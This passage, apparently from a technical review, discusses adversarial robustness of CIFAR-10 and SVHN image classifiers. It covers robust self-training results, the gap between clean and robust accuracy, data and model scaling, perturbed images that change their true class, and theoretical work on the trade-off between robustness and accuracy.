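Raghunathan and colleagues then tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with the 500K set. They used a small network, WRN-40-2, and weighted clean and perturbed images equally in the loss. Besides small pixel changes, they tried rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. For these, they trained either on one random transformation of each image or on the worst of ten.

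| Perturbation | Clean: standard | Clean: adversarial | Clean: RST | Robust: adversarial | Robust: RST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% | 95.58% | 85.59% | 88.74% |
| Pixels, 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% | 95.15% | 77.87% | 83.50% |
| Rotation and shift, worst of ten | 94.6% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Rotation and shift, random | 94.6% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 67.7% | 70.9% |

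Robust accuracy is measured against a 40-step PGD attack with five random starts in the first two rows, and against a grid of 775 rotations and shifts in the other two. The "adversarial" columns give results for networks trained without unlabeled images, including the one trained on random transformations.

Robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than standard training in every row, as the theorem predicts. This included the rotations, where robust training alone already helped slightly. However, the standard network was trained without the unlabeled images. Ordinary self-training on those images also raises clean accuracy slightly, so they probably account for part of the gain.

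The benefit was larger with fewer labels. When Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the labeled set to as little as a tenth of its size, the student's clean error was up to 20% lower than the standard network's. However, the theorem's prediction fails at the full perturbation limit.

### The gap at 8/255

With a WRN-28-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, robust self-training with TRADES reached 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the published TRADES model. With plain adversarial training in place of TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. Both are clear improvements, but the teacher's accuracy was 96.0%, so the TRADES student was 6.3 points less accurate than its teacher, whereas the theorem implies no loss.

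Wrong pseudo-labels cannot be the main reason for the lower clean accuracy, because ordinary self-training with the same pseudo-labels reached 96.4%. Similarly, on SVHN, Carmon and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 94.7% to 97.1% with pseudo-labels, and true labels would have added only another 0.4 points.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of loss. The student trained with plain adversarial training had 2.1 points higher clean accuracy than the one trained with TRADES, but 4.6 points lower robust accuracy under PGD. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a WRN-28-10 trained on several perturbation limits at once. Showing it clean images more often raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. The same change improved both figures for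 a ResNet-18, so the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is not fixed.

More data and larger networks also narrow the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples, most of them generated images. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 4 and 14 points higher than Carmon and colleagues' student. If robustness alone explained the student's low clean accuracy, a far more robust network should have had even lower clean accuracy.

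Data probably matter more than size here, because a much smaller WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, still reached 93.11%. But these experiments changed the data, the network and the amount of training together, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. The capacity explanation also has some direct support from a small network. Raghunathan and colleagues had used perturbation limits of 1/255 and 2/255 because their WRN-40-2 could not fit stronger perturbations even on the training images.

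The WRN-94-16 is still 2.3 points less accurate than the 96.0% teacher. This gap understates the accuracy lost to robustness, since ordinary training of such a large network on so many images would probably do better than 96.0%. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture, which was possible for 41 of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The robust models' clean accuracy was 7.92 points lower on average and at least 2.18 points lower in every case. The average gap was 13.96 points on CIFAR-100 but only 4.04 on CIFAR-10 with an l2 limit of 0.5, which allows weaker attacks. These figures may also be too low, because some of the robust models had extra training images that the ordinary networks lacked.

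### Whether the two goals conflict

Some of the gap may be unavoidable if perturbations of 8/255 can change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Based on classifications by three team members and GPT-4, they judged 727 of the perturbed versions invalid, meaning that the images no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

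That is about 7% of the whole test set, so the assumption that perturbations never change the correct answer is false for these images. There were only four raters, and three of them knew what the study was about. Still, the result weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that people are both accurate and robust at this limit.

The team's preliminary tests suggest that invalid images also arise during training, where they could lower clean accuracy. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer and the label remains "horse", training on that image makes the network less confident about real deer. Nobody has measured by how many points this lowers clean accuracy.

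Robustness and clean accuracy can also conflict when every label stays correct. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training in its model loses a constant amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, because the most robust classifier uses different weights from the most accurate one. The earlier Gaussian example with strong and weak coordinates had the same conflict, but there clean accuracy fell by less than 0.02 points.

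*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundaries of the most robust and the most accurate classifier for tasks with two classes, allowing classifiers of any complexity. The distance between the boundaries is at most proportional to √ε, where ε is the perturbation limit, and to ε if the accurate boundary is smooth enough. The conflict between robustness and accuracy should therefore shrink as ε does, which fits the absence of any loss of accuracy at 1/255 and 2/255.

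This result barely constrains the number of misclassified images, since many images may lie in even a narrow strip between the boundaries. The version for finite data needs more than about ε^(−1.5d) examples, where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this number has almost 7,000 digits.

At least some of the lost accuracy seems to bring no robustness. *Robust Alignment* describes an experiment with a ResNet-18 on training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255 changes the prediction. Much weaker attacks on these images hardly affected the network's robustness, and attacks of a suitable strength improved its clean accuracy. Weaker attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

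This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who got their best results by attacking only the quarter of images in each batch with the smallest margins. But that quarter probably includes many images that are near the boundary yet more than 0.8/255 from it, and those may be the ones worth attacking at full strength.
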